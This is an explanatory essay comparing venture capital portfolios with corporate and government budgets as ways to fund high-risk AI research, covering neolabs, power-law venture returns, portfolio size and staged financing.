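# Venture capital portfolios and large-organisation budgets as ways to fund high-risk AI research

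## The argument and the institutions it compares

Venture capital is money that professional investors put into young private companies in exchange for shares. Most of these companies fail or return little, as investors expect, but one very large success can make up for all the losses. Since about 2024, some venture investors have funded artificial intelligence (AI) research in the same way, by backing laboratories that have nothing to sell yet. *Billion-Dollar AI Startups With No Products, No Revenues, Eager Investors* (Low, 2026) reprints a Wall Street Journal report by Kate Clark in which Pete Sonsini, an investor at Laude Ventures, calls a venture-backed lab "a new thing".

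The practice has come with an argument that a venture fund can back many speculative AI projects that will probably fail, while a publicly traded company or a government agency cannot. On this view, shareholders or auditors will hold each visible failure against the managers who approved it. Likomanova makes a version of this argument in *The Rise of Neolabs and The Talent Squeeze*, writing that large technology companies are "structurally disincentivized" from leaving the transformer, the neural-network design behind almost all current language models, after spending billions on it, while new labs start fresh. Likomanova works for a venture firm that owns stakes in such labs, and several others who make the argument have a similar interest in it.

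### Venture capital funds

A venture capital fund pools outside investors' money to buy stakes in young private companies, and usually lasts about ten years. The outside investors, or limited partners, are mostly pension funds, university endowments, insurers, foundations and rich individuals. They commit a fixed sum at the start and pay it in as the fund asks for it, with heavy penalties for missed payments. The general partners, who run the venture firm, decide which companies get the money and typically contribute 1% or 2% of the fund themselves.

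Because the fund buys shares instead of lending, its gains have no upper limit. A lender can get back at most the loan plus interest, while a shareholder can lose the whole stake or make fifty times its value if the company grows enough. Investors express the result as a return multiple, the money returned divided by the money invested, so 0x is a total loss and 10x is ten times the stake. The fund normally collects only when another company buys the start-up or the start-up lists on a stock exchange. The partners have to arrange this within the life of the fund, plus any extension, which may add a few years.

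The partners' pay follows a standard formula, set out in Collab Fund's *How A 10-year Fund Life Impacts Your Startup*: a fee of 2% a year and 20% of the profits, called carried interest. In a $100 million fund, the partners receive $2 million a year for the first four years, while they are choosing companies. After that, the 2% applies only to the money they have invested. If the companies return $300 million, the profit is $200 million and the partners take $40 million of it. If the companies return $80 million, there is no profit to share and the partners receive only their fees. Because carried interest depends on the whole fund's profit, a company that goes to zero costs the partners little as long as another more than makes up for it. Litvak (2009), in *Venture Capital Limited Partnership Agreements*, adds a third element of pay that most accounts leave out, the rules on when partners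 receive their share, which often amount to an interest-free loan from the limited partners.

Venture partners still face some outside judgement. Because their fee shrinks after the fourth year, they tend to raise their next fund before then, when few of their companies are likely to have been sold or listed. Limited partners must then decide whether to commit again based on little more than the prices other investors have recently paid for shares in the same start-ups.

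### Large organisations

The other side of the comparison is the large organisation, either a stock-market-listed company or a public body that must account to others for its spending. Anyone can buy a listed company's shares and sell them the same day, whereas a limited partner commits to a fund for a decade. The company publishes its profits at regular intervals, and its shareholders elect a board that can dismiss the chief executive.

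Research in such a company competes with every other use of money in a yearly cycle. McKinsey's *Keep calm and allocate capital* describes how most large corporations review their strategy, draw up a financial plan for the next three to seven years, and then write a highly detailed budget for the first of those years. The consultants complain that the process takes months and leaves too little room to move money during the year. The board oversees the outcome, and EY's *How board oversight of capital allocation can drive strategy* ranks this oversight among the board's most important duties.

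Below the board, divisional managers propose projects and headquarters accepts or rejects them. *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* (Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes, 2024) reports a 2010 survey of finance chiefs at 115 Western European companies. Nearly all the companies required central approval for major investments. Many finance chiefs believed that divisional managers overstated the prospects of their own projects, and companies commonly responded by raising the hurdle rate, the minimum expected return required for approval. Yet about 40% of capital spending went ahead without headquarters' explicit approval. The survey covered all kinds of investment, and most of the companies were not technology firms, so it provides little evidence about research laboratories.

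A closer example is Alphabet, Google's parent company. According to *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*, a note to Alphabet's 2025 accounts, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, allocates resources to the company's segments in an annual planning process, then compares their operating profit with the plan. Alphabet counts some of its work on general AI models, and the computing power that work uses, at group level rather than in those segments, so the cost does not reduce the profit reported for the search or cloud business.

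A public body, such as a government research agency, spends money that a legislature or ministry has granted, usually for a stated purpose and period, and auditors later check whether it kept to the terms. It rarely owns a share of what its research makes possible. An official who approves a successful project gets some credit at most, without the large personal profit that a venture partner can make from a successful investment.

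### Frontier labs and neolabs

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains some of the world's most capable AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI and Anthropic, which grew with money from private investors, and Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, so the comparison has frontier labs on both sides. Radical Ventures, Likomanova's employer, treats the two start-ups as proof that a new team can reach the frontier. OpenAI, founded in 2015, spent a few years on varied research and then staked the company on the unproven idea that a transformer would become far more capable if it were made much larger and trained on much more data. Seven people who shared this belief left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021.

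A neolab is a newer kind of institution, a research-first AI start-up that raises large sums before it has a product. The founders are usually researchers from frontier labs or universities. The best known is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded in June 2024. By January 2026 it had raised $3 billion, most recently at a valuation of $32 billion. Sutskever has said publicly only that there are some promising ideas to investigate. Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026) reports a count by the venture firm Leonis Capital of 119 neolabs, which have raised $94.3 billion since 2024.

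The distinction between the two kinds of lab is loose. In *The Neolab Wild West*, Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues (2026) group Safe Superintelligence with OpenAI and Anthropic as "frontier generalists", though Radical Ventures and Clark both call it a neolab. The useful test is whether a lab has already trained a leading model or only intends to. A lab can also change from one kind to the other. Likomanova writes that OpenAI resembled a neolab between 2018 and 2022, until the success of ChatGPT turned it into a product company.

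Jerry Tworek, who joined OpenAI in 2019 when it had about 30 staff and later worked on its reasoning models, left for roughly this reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* summarises an interview in which Tworek says that risky fundamental research is no longer possible at OpenAI. He blames the priority given to user growth, the need to keep showing strength to justify the cost of chips, rigid teams, and salaries so high that researchers will not risk their jobs. Supporters of venture funding can cite his account, but OpenAI was itself an unlisted company funded by private investors. Tworek describes the effect of having a product and competitors, which a successful neolab would presumably also have.

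### High-variance research bets

A high-variance research bet is a project that will probably fail but could pay back many times its cost. Variance measures how widely outcomes spread around their average, and projects with the same average return can differ greatly in variance. Suppose a project returns M times its cost with probability p, and otherwise nothing. Its expected return multiple is p × M, and its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is M × √(p(1 − p)). A project with a 5% chance of returning 40x has an expected multiple of 2x and a standard deviation of about 8.7x. A project with an 80% chance of returning 2.5x has the same expected multiple but a standard deviation of only 1x. An investor who cared only about the average would be indifferent between them, but a manager who has to explain the result would not be, because the first project loses everything 95%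 of the time.

The neolab Flapping Airplanes is a clear example of a high-risk venture investment. Ben Spector, then a doctoral student at Stanford, founded it with his brother Asher and Aidan Smith. In January 2026 it raised $180 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, with 11 employees and no idea for a product. Its early aim is to train AI models on much less data than they now need. In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, Cahn explains that the investment firm Sequoia backed the lab because it sees data efficiency as the bottleneck to the next advance in AI. A method for training on less data could be worth a great deal to anyone who trains models, but if the lab doesn't find one, its investors will own part of a company with little of value. Another backer, the venture firm GV, belongs to Alphabet, according to Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*, so a listed company also has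 a stake in the lab.

A project can cost far more than that without being a bet of this kind. Alphabet's long-lived assets, which include data centres, offices and leases, grew from $185 billion to $262 billion during 2025. Alphabet could lose a lot of money on that expansion if demand for computing falls short. But engineers know how to build a data centre, and if one AI model disappoints, the same machines can run another or serve cloud customers. The expansion is therefore unlikely to return either nothing or forty times the outlay. A high-variance bet can also be fairly small by the standards of the field. *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Adaption Labs, which Hooker started after leaving the AI company Cohere, raised that sum for work on smaller models.

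A long project is not necessarily high-variance. The Framingham Heart Study, which the United States government began in 1948, has followed the health of families in one Massachusetts town for more than seven decades. Its most valuable findings took years, but every round of examinations added usable data, and the chance of ending up with nothing was small.

Evidence that companies cut long projects does not, on its own, show that they avoid risky ones, though people who write about corporate research often treat the two as the same. Quartz, for example, blames the pursuit of shareholder value for the decline of company laboratories, arguing that research with a payoff ten years away became impossible to defend. But a shareholder who objects to that delay may still tolerate a quick gamble, and may reject a slow project that is nearly certain to succeed.

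Whether a project counts as high-variance can also change over time. Scaling up transformers was a gamble when OpenAI started doing it. After ChatGPT, it became the industry's standard method and grew more expensive but less uncertain.

### The five premises

With these terms in place, the case for venture funding comes down to five premises:

1. Returns to research bets are so uneven that a few successes pay for all the failures.
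2. A venture fund can collect those returns by holding many bets, cutting off the losers and leaving the researchers alone.
3. Shareholders punish managers for visible losses, so managers who answer to them avoid projects that are likely to produce such losses.
4. Budgeting, accounting and public-spending rules add to that pressure.
5. Frontier AI research consists of high-variance bets.

Radical Ventures relies on premise 1 when it writes that most neolabs will not reach the frontier, but that the one that does "may justify the entire portfolio". Sceptics can accept that most will not reach it. Ashu Garg of Foundation Capital told Clark that the vast majority of neolabs will end up only incrementally better than the alternatives, and that being incrementally better is worth nothing. The two sides disagree about whether the winner will be large enough to justify the portfolio, and whether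 any given fund will own part of it.

There is some tension within premise 2, because investors have to watch a project to know whether it is failing and should be cut off, which makes it harder to leave researchers alone. Leonis Capital points out in its report that backers of drug companies can follow clinical trials, which have fixed stages and a regulator at the end, while a neolab's backers see only occasional outside signs of progress.

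Premise 3 rests on an idea about what outsiders can observe, which the economist Bengt Holmström worked out formally in the 1980s. In its strong form, the premise is that large organisations cannot fund high-variance research. In its weaker form, it is only that they fund less of it than they would if nobody were watching their losses. One listed company that funded such research for years would refute the strong form, but would not settle whether the weaker one is true.

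The rules in premise 4 are often called "fiscal rules". For a company, these are the budget, accounting and tax rules that determine how and when spending shows up in its results. For a government, they are limits on public spending and borrowing, and the conditions attached to each year's money. Both senses apply here because the argument compares venture funds with companies and public bodies, but a rule of one kind may have no counterpart in the other. For example, a research tax credit is irrelevant to an agency that pays no tax.

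Premise 5 connects the other four to AI. If most of what frontier labs do is closer to building a data centre than to founding Flapping Airplanes, large organisations would be well placed to do it even if the first four premises were true. Tworek complains that all the major labs are optimising the same transformer technology. This supports the view that big labs avoid risk, but it also suggests that a lab can stay at the frontier without taking much risk.

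## How a few large successes pay for many failures

The evidence for premise 1, that a few successes pay for all the failures, comes from decades of venture investment, very little of which went to research labs. In 1999 the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins each put $12.5 million into Google, then one of several competing search engines. Sequoia's stake was worth more than $4 billion, or more than 320 times its cost, by the time the firm sold it in 2005. That return would cover the total loss of 319 other investments of the same size. But one famous case doesn't show how often such gains occur, and estimating that requires data on the failures as well.

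### What past investments returned

Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, used a commercial database to find the American start-ups that received their first early-stage venture money between 1985 and 2009. They compared what investors put into each company with what came out when it was sold, listed or went bankrupt. About 55% of the companies ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the money supplied about half of the gross return.

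Gross return includes the money originally invested, so the top 6% of companies must have produced well over half of the profit. Suppose investors had put the same amount into every company and doubled their money overall. For every $100 invested, the top 6% would have received $6 and returned $100, a profit of $94. The other 94% would have received $94 and also returned $100, a profit of $6.

Many companies in the database never reported a final value. Kerr and his co-authors assumed that acquisitions with no published price had returned 1.5 times their cost, and that companies with no new funding for three years had returned a quarter of their cost. They say the result holds under a wide range of other assumptions. They also cite an earlier study of eleven early-stage venture firms, in which 64% of investments lost money and the 8% that returned more than five times their cost produced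 about 60% of the gross return.

Correlation Ventures, a venture firm that chooses investments with a statistical model, found slightly worse odds. Levine (2014), in *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think*, describes the firm's study of more than 21,000 financing rounds between 2004 and 2013. About 65% of the rounds returned less than the money invested, and 4% returned more than ten times that amount. Levine, a venture investor, had previously used the industry's rule of thumb that a third of investments fail, a third break even and a third do well. The firm later studied more than 27,000 investments from 2009 to 2018, and Levine (2019), in *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much*, concluded that outcomes had changed little.

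These percentages count each round equally. Wccftech's *VCs Lose a Lot of Money Hunting for the 10x Return* quotes Correlation Ventures' own summary, which also counts by dollars and finds that 51% of the capital lost money, so larger rounds failed somewhat less often than small ones. But larger rounds weren't more likely to return ten times or more, since less than 4% of the capital did.

A third set of data comes from AngelList, an online platform through which individuals invest in start-ups. Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, examined 1,808 investments made on the platform before the companies' third main funding round (Series C). Every investment was at least a year old and had either ended or changed in value by June 2019. Among those that had made money, 1% had returned at least 22 times the money invested, and the best had returned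 more than 100 times. Many of these returns existed only on paper, because AngelList valued each unsold stake at the price in the company's latest round. A separate AngelList analysis of investment vehicles that each backed one company found that gains and losses in the bottom 90% roughly cancelled out, so all the net gain came from the top 10%.

All such figures probably make venture capital look better than it is, because a return becomes visible only when a company lists, finds a buyer or raises more money, and successful companies are more likely to do these things. When the economist Cochrane corrected for the missing failures, the average logarithmic return, a measure that gives less weight to huge gains, fell from 108% to 15%. Returns remained extremely volatile after the correction, so the evidence that they are uneven is stronger than the evidence for their average size.

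### The power law

Economists and investors usually describe returns like these with a power law, a formula in which larger outcomes become rarer at a steady rate. The chance that a bet returns at least x times its cost is

P(X ≥ x) = (m/x)^(a − 1)

where m is the smallest possible return and a controls how quickly the chances shrink as x grows. A lower a makes enormous returns more common.

Farina, Arpaia and colleagues compared the Correlation Ventures and AngelList studies with other data, including private figures from their own firm, Moonfire Ventures, in *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction* (2023). They settled on a = 2.05 and m = 0.35. With an exponent of a − 1 = 1.05, the chance of a return of at least 1x is 0.35^1.05, or about 33%. Each tenfold increase in the target return makes reaching it about 11 times less likely.

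| Return multiple | Chance that one bet reaches it | Part of the average that comes from smaller returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 33% | 0.4x |
| 10x | 3.0% | 1.1x |
| 50x | 0.55% | 1.6x |
| 100x | 0.26% | 1.8x |
| 1,000x | 0.024% | 2.4x |
| 20,000x | 0.001% | 3.1x |

These odds are close to what investors have seen. Under the formula, 67% of bets return less than 1x and 3% return more than 10x, compared with 65% and 4% in the Correlation Ventures data. About 6% return more than 5x, the same share that Kerr's team found.

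If each bet independently has a 0.26% chance of returning 100x, a fund with n bets has a 1 − (1 − 0.0026)^n chance of holding at least one 100x winner. That chance is about 5% with 20 bets and 41% with 200, and it reaches 50% at roughly 260. A typical fund makes 25 to 40 investments, according to Levine's *VC Fund Returns Are More Skewed Than You Think*, so its chance is between 6% and 10%.

The average return of a power law is m(a − 1)/(a − 2). With these numbers it is 0.35 × 1.05/0.05, or 7.35x, a high return for an investment that loses money two times out of three. However, this average depends heavily on a, because the denominator, a − 2, is close to zero. If a were 2.3 instead of 2.05, the average would fall to about 1.5x, and at 2.5 it would be barely above 1x. If a were 2 or less, the average would be infinite.

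Othman estimated a at about 2.3, which conflicts with the lower figure less than it seems to. Othman fitted the formula only to investments that made money, because the losing ones did not follow a power law. If both fits start at 1x, about one winner in 400 reaches 100x under Othman's estimate, compared with one in 126 under Farina's. Even large datasets contain few investments that successful, so it is hard to tell which estimate is more accurate.

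### Missing the largest winner

Most of the 7.35x average comes from outcomes that a single fund is unlikely to see. Outcomes below 50x contribute only 1.6x of it, and all outcomes below 1,000x together contribute 2.4x. About one bet in 4,250 reaches 1,000x, so a fund with 30 companies will almost certainly not own one. Most funds would therefore do much worse than the average even if every partner chose companies equally well.

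Farina and his colleagues caution that their fit understates losses. Its minimum return of 0.35x implies that even the worst investment gives back 35% of the money, while in practice most losing investments return nothing. Among AngelList's losing investments, the average loss was 81%. Farina and his colleagues therefore stretch the losing outcomes down towards zero, which lowers the average return by about 0.16x.

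They also caution that the formula allows returns of any size. They report that the largest returns of the past two decades have ranged from 50x to 1,000x, with rare exceptions such as the first outside investment in Google, which may have returned about 20,000x. Yet 58% of the formula's 7.35x average comes from returns above 20,000x. If every return above 50x were reduced to 50x, the average would fall to 1.9x. Allowing for the deeper losses as well would reduce it to about 1.7x, before fees.

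The data from Kerr and his co-authors also suggest that the formula overstates how much the largest returns contribute. Bets above 5x supply 88% of all the money returned in the formula, but about half in the data. Leaving out every return above 100x lowers the formula's share to 49%. The comparison is rough, because Kerr's team counted actual dollars and the formula treats every bet as the same size. Still, an average return of about 2x is much more plausible than 7.35x.

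Even with this lower average, missing a winner costs a fund far more than backing a failure. If a fund splits its money equally among 20 companies, a company that fails completely loses it 5% of the fund, while passing up a company that would have returned 100x gives up five times the whole fund. Venture investors seem to understand this, and some publicise their mistakes. The firm Bessemer keeps a list of successful companies it turned down, including Google, whose founders a partner declined to meet.

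### Holding many bets or choosing a few

Investors disagree about how many companies to back when a few large successes pay for many failures. Peter Thiel, who turned an early $500,000 investment in Facebook into about $1.1 billion, advises choosing only seven or eight, each with a realistic chance of returning at least ten times the money. On this view, adding mediocre ideas dilutes the best ones.

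Othman tested the advice by drawing 50,000 random portfolios of 10 companies from the 1,808 in the AngelList data. The most common result was a small gain. An investor who had put an equal amount into every company would have beaten 66% of these portfolios before fees, and 74% after fees were deducted from both. The typical portfolio of 10 had none of the exceptional winners that the full portfolio included. Because the draws were random, they don't test Thiel's claim that he chooses better than chance.

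Real portfolios on AngelList show the same pattern. Koh and Othman (2020), in *How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns*, studied more than 10,000 investors and found that each additional company was associated with a median annual return 0.09 percentage points higher. Investors who hold many companies may also have more money or experience, so the extra companies may not have caused the whole gain. AngelList also has a commercial interest in the result, because it offers a fund that invests in many companies.

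The most ambitious argument for breadth concerns the seed stage, usually the first round with outside investors. In 2019 AngelList argued that seed investors would do best by backing every credible deal, because the regret from missing the best one is theoretically infinite. Abe Othman explains the mathematics in the Kauffman Fellows interview *Venture Returns with Abe Othman of AngelList*. For almost any other kind of return, more random bets reduce risk and leave the expected return unchanged. At the seed stage, returns in AngelList's data fit a power law with no finite average, so every added bet raises the expected return.

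This depends on a being 2 or less. With Farina's value of 2.05, the average is finite, and making more bets does not raise it but does make a fund more likely to come near it. That is still valuable when most small funds fall well short. AngelList's claim also applies only to the youngest companies, since the advantage of backing everything disappears in later rounds, according to Wccftech's *AngelList Research*. In practice, nobody can buy every seed deal, and Othman has since published *The Impossibility of “Indexing” Seed*.

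Farina and his colleagues simulated funds with between 1 and 300 companies, drawing each company's return from the power law, with the losses extended towards zero. Among 100,000 simulated funds with 100 companies each, none returned less than 0.55x, and with 300 companies, none returned less than 0.8x. Larger funds were also much more likely to double their money, but the chance of returning five or ten times the fund hardly changed with size.

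The results reversed for investors who chose badly. The simulation represented them with a = 2.5, which gives an average return of about 1x before the correction for losses. These investors did best by making as few bets as possible and hoping to get lucky. A broad portfolio earns roughly the average return of the investments open to the investor, so it helps only when that average is good. An investor whom the best founders always turn down would gain nothing by investing in more of the remaining companies.

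The dispute therefore depends on how well investors can choose. Kerr's team studied the records of one successful venture firm that had invested more than $1 billion. The firm's partners scored each company at the time of the first investment, and the correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was only 0.1, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Companies that returned more than three times the money invested had received much the same scores as those that lost money. The partners may still have chosen better than chance, because they had already rejected many other companies and the records do not show how those would have done.

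Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026), in *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, used data on 26,522 start-ups and 8,249 investors, and replaced each investor's companies with random ones from the same year, industry and region. The real portfolios were no more likely than the random ones to achieve high returns, but they were about two percentage points less likely to contain only companies that failed to raise more money. Even the best investors did no better than the luckiest random portfolios.

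The comparison has a serious weakness in how it measures success. The researchers could not see company valuations, so they divided the size of a company's next funding round by the size of its current one. A company that grew steadily through several rounds and then returned its first investors 300 times their money might look ordinary on this measure. The study is good evidence that investors cannot reliably predict the next round, but weaker evidence about the rare winners that decide a fund's result.

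Some investors also seem to choose better than others. Karlsen, Kisseleva and colleagues (2024), in *Are Some Angels Better than Others?*, studied angel investors, who put their own money into start-ups. Most of the investments lost money, but the top 1% returned more than 50 times their cost, and the average investment doubled. Differences between investors explained an important part of the variation in returns. The better angels knew more about the industry and start-ups. Wealthier angels got into better companies but earned less than other investors in the same companies.

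That last finding may reflect the prices the wealthier angels paid. Othman (2025), in *Are “Consensus” Seed Rounds Better?*, argues that founders with good reputations or early sales charge more for their shares, so investors gain only a little by spotting them. If so, skill in choosing companies helps, but not enough to make up for holding very few of them.

Skilled investors can also gain more than average ones from adding companies to a portfolio. *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (2026) compares an average portfolio with a more selective one, at sizes from 5 to 40 companies. The selective portfolio is expected to hold more unicorns, start-ups worth at least $1 billion, and its lead grows with every company added. At every size, it is also less likely to hold no unicorns, though each added company reduces that risk by less than the one before. A good investor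 would therefore want more companies than Thiel suggests, as long as their quality doesn't fall.

### What funds have earned

The typical venture fund falls well behind the best. *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* (2026), by Carta, whose software keeps financial records for start-ups and investment funds, covers 2,906 funds and compares those that began in the same year. Its usual measure is the cash a fund has paid out plus the estimated value of what it still holds, divided by the money investors put in. The median fund that began in 2017 stood at 1.89x, while a fund needed 2.53x to be in the top quarter and 4.08x to be in the top tenth. For funds that began in 2019, the figures were 1.33x, 1.9x and 3.01x.

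The typical fund has therefore gained on paper, but modestly for an investment that ties up money for a decade. Levine writes that venture funds aim to return about three times the money after fees, but the median fund in both groups falls far short of that. His example of a $100 million fund with 30 investments shows why. Each investment gets a little over $3 million, so even a 20x winner returns less than 70% of the fund, and the typical fund has no winner larger than that. Levine concludes that firms should probably make more bets, and recalls another investor, David Cohen, telling him that the key to success in venture capital was "luck".

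Much of this value is still on paper. Carta's *VC Fund Performance* (2026) reports that, as of the end of March, fewer than 20% of the funds from 2017 and 2018 had paid out as much cash as their investors had put in. *Fund Benchmarks* (Othman, 2026) reports that AngelList's median 2017 fund had paid out 0.34x in cash as of July 2026. Its median 2021 fund was worth 1.12x on paper. Some of the remaining companies may yet become large winners, but the 2017 and 2018 funds were supposed to be near the end of their lives by now.

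In Carta's sample, 89% of funds are below $100 million, so the largest venture firms may do better. For most of these funds, successes have paid for the failures on paper but not yet in cash. The claim that a few winners cover everything else fits venture capital as a whole much better than it fits a randomly chosen fund.

### What the arithmetic needs

These calculations assume that each bet is a small part of the fund. If one company takes half the money and fails, the loss can be offset only if an investment in the other half does extremely well. Venture firms keep their early bets small through staged financing, giving more money only as a company makes progress. But most venture money no longer goes into small rounds. Garfinkle's *In 2026 so far, U.S. VCs have deployed...* (2026) puts American venture investment at $412.7 billion for the first half of 2026, already 30% more than in all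 of 2025. Dina's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (2026) reports that rounds of at least $100 million received most of that money, leaving about $50 billion for smaller rounds. A large round can still be a small bet for each investor if many of them share it, or if the fund is enormous.

A fund must also make many investments. Even with 200 companies, several times more than usual, it has only a 41% chance of backing a 100x winner. Few funds could make 200 investments in labs that raise hundreds of millions of dollars each, and there may not be 200 such labs worth backing.

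The independence of the bets matters just as much, because bets that succeed or fail together give a fund fewer separate chances of a large success. Suppose the 200 companies fell into 10 groups of 20, and every company in a group had the same result. The fund would have only 10 chances, and the probability of holding a 100x winner would fall from 41% to 2.6%. The average return would stay the same, because the fund would own 20 winners at once whenever a group succeeded. Several AI labs pursuing the same idea could behave a little like one of these groups.

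Liang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Picking Winners*, found a milder version of the same effect in a model based on 9,255 venture deals. They estimated how often companies with similar founders, locations and markets succeeded together. Including these links barely changed the expected number of successes, but made modest numbers less likely and very large numbers more likely. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because about 9% of the deals in their data succeeded, compared with roughly 2% in the wider market, and because they assigned each deal's chance of success by rule.

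Finally, returns need room to grow, and the price an investor pays sets a practical limit on the gain. An investor who bought into Flapping Airplanes at a $1.5 billion valuation would need the lab to be worth $150 billion for a 100x return, and more if it sold new shares along the way. An investor who bought into Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion would need it to reach at least $3.2 trillion.

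In the simulations by Farina and his colleagues, a limit on returns also weakens the case for investing in many companies. With a maximum of 50x, a fund's chance of doubling its money rises until it holds about 40 companies, then starts to fall. It falls because extra bets bring the fund's return closer to the average, which is only about 1.7x with that limit.

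## What venture investors control and what they leave alone

Holding many bets gives a fund more chances of a large success, but premise 2 also concerns how investors treat each project after investing. Apart from ending funding for unsuccessful projects, they are supposed to be hands-off, neither directing a project's content nor closely supervising its managers.

Venture investors appear to leave most research decisions to founders. Some supervise the company much more closely than others. They rarely promise further funding, so an investor who never questions a lab's ideas may still refuse to pay for another year of work on them.

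### Staged financing

Venture investors rarely give a company all its funding at once. Under staged financing, they pay for a period of work, review the results and then decide whether to pay for the next. This gives them an abandonment option, which is the right to stop funding a project after seeing early results.

Suppose a project costs 100 and has a 5% chance of paying 1,500. Its average payoff is 75, so an investor who funds all of it at once loses 25 on average. Now suppose the researchers can start with an experiment that uses up 10 of the 100. The result is good in 20% of cases, and the project then has a 25% chance of success. In the other 80% of cases the result is bad and the project has no chance. The investor pays the remaining 90 only after a good result, so the average gain is

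0.2 × (0.25 × 1,500 − 90) − 10 = 47.

| What happens | Chance | Gain or loss if funded all at once | Gain or loss if funded in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad first result | 80% | −100 | −10 |
| Good first result, then failure | 15% | −100 | −100 |
| Good first result, then success | 5% | +1,400 | +1,400 |
| Average | | −25 | +47 |

The project still fails 95% of the time. The improvement of 72 comes entirely from not spending the last 90 in the four out of five cases where the experiment goes badly. Staging may also help explain why larger rounds lost money less often than small ones in the Correlation Ventures data, since investors reserve larger sums for companies they know more about.

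This works only if the experiment is informative. If a good result raised the chance of success only from 5% to 9.3%, the investor would just break even. If it left the chance at 5%, the investor would have no reason to pay the remaining 90 whatever the result, and so no reason to pay for the experiment.

An experiment can be worth paying for even when the project it tests would lose money on average. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, give the example of an $11 million project with a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion, which loses $1 million on average. If an experiment could show that the project had either a 10% chance or none, an investor could pay up to $8.9 million for it before deciding whether to invest the $11 million, and still not lose money on average.

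Cheaper experiments also make much larger projects possible. In the same example, if the experiment cost $5.5 million instead of $8.9 million, the investor could afford a second stage of $45 million instead of $11 million. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf see this happening in nuclear energy, where a test reactor can cost up to $4 billion but engineers can now simulate the inside of a reactor on a computer. Bill Gates, who backed the nuclear start-up TerraPower, has credited advances in supercomputing for the return of nuclear start-ups.

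Staging also exposes a company to what Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call financing risk. A start-up with good early results may still close if investors in general have pulled back by the time it needs its next round. Investors can guard against this by providing more money at the start, but then they lose the option to abandon the project before spending that money. The choice is hardest for the most novel projects, because that option is worth most for them.

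Venture investors are more willing to try novel ideas when money is plentiful. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf studied start-ups that received their first venture money between 1984 and 2004. Those first funded in boom years were more likely to fail, but among the companies that reached the stock market, they had higher valuations, more patents and more citations to those patents. The same investors, including the most experienced, changed what they backed as conditions changed, so careless newcomers can't explain the whole pattern. A venture fund's willingness to gamble therefore depends partly on the mood of other investors, even if it has no shareholders who can sell its shares every day.

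A very large first round, such as some neolabs have raised, protects a lab from financing risk but weakens its investors' abandonment option. They may keep part of that option, because investors with enough control can close a company and recover its unspent money.

### "Spray and pray"

The most hands-off style of venture investing is known as "spray and pray". Investors put a little money into many start-ups, take little part in running them and drop most of them after the first round. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) traces its spread to 2006, when Amazon began renting out computing power and storage over the internet.

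Cloud computing made it cheaper to find out whether an internet company would succeed, though not much cheaper to run a successful one. Before it, a web start-up had to buy servers for customers who might never come. Afterwards, it could rent a few and add more as customers arrived. Renting costs more per unit than owning, and the file-storage company Dropbox, which started in 2007, moved off Amazon's machines once it was large enough to run its own.

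Ewens and his co-authors used this change as a natural experiment. They compared start-ups in eight industries that gained from cloud computing, including software, retail and consumer information services, with start-ups in industries that gained little, such as drugs, medical devices, semiconductors and energy. They sorted the industries by how often company descriptions contained words such as "online" and "web". Their data covered the first funding rounds of 8,961 American start-ups between 2002 and 2010. A general boom in venture capital would have affected both groups, so they measured how much more start-ups changed in the industries that gained from cloud computing than in the others.

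First rounds in the cloud industries shrank by 15% to 27% relative to those in other industries, a fall of $670,000 to $1.3 million. Three years after their first round, surviving start-ups in both groups had raised similar totals, which suggests that investors had only postponed larger payments until they knew more. The number of cloud-industry start-ups receiving a first round rose from about 375 a year to more than 700.

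Investors also supervised these companies less. Among venture firms that had made at least three investments before 2006, the chance that an investor took a board seat in the first round fell by about five percentage points. This was a large fall, since only 14% of the start-ups with usable records had an investor on the board from the first round. These firms' start-ups also became about five points less likely to raise more money or reach a sale or listing, and five points more likely to fail. Across all investors, including newcomers, the changes in board seats, later funding and failure were smaller and could have been due to chance.

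More failures might mean that investors had started backing worse companies or that they had started backing more long shots. Ewens and his colleagues distinguish bad companies from long shots, which are less likely to succeed than other companies but worth just as much if they do. Suppose a company needs $4 million to reach its second round and would be worth $30 million if it got there. An investor will fund the first round only if the chance of getting there is at least 4/30, or about 13%. If the first round costs $2 million, a chance of about 6.7% is enough, so longer shots become worth backing.

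Long shots that survive should also rise more in value, because their success is less expected. In a competitive market, a company with a 20% chance of reaching the second round would rise fivefold in value if it got there, and one with a 10% chance would rise tenfold. Ewens and his colleagues found that valuations in the cloud industries rose by nearly 20% more between the first and second rounds than those in other industries. Investors also backed younger founders and fewer people who had started a company before. Both findings fit the idea that investors were taking longer shots. But the valuation evidence is more limited than the rest, because the researchers had figures for only 1,066 of the start-ups.

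The main effects disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis as if cloud computing had arrived a year earlier or later, which supports their explanation. Two of the three researchers advise and invest in Correlation Ventures, which supplied some of the data, but the basic pattern also appears in a standard commercial database.

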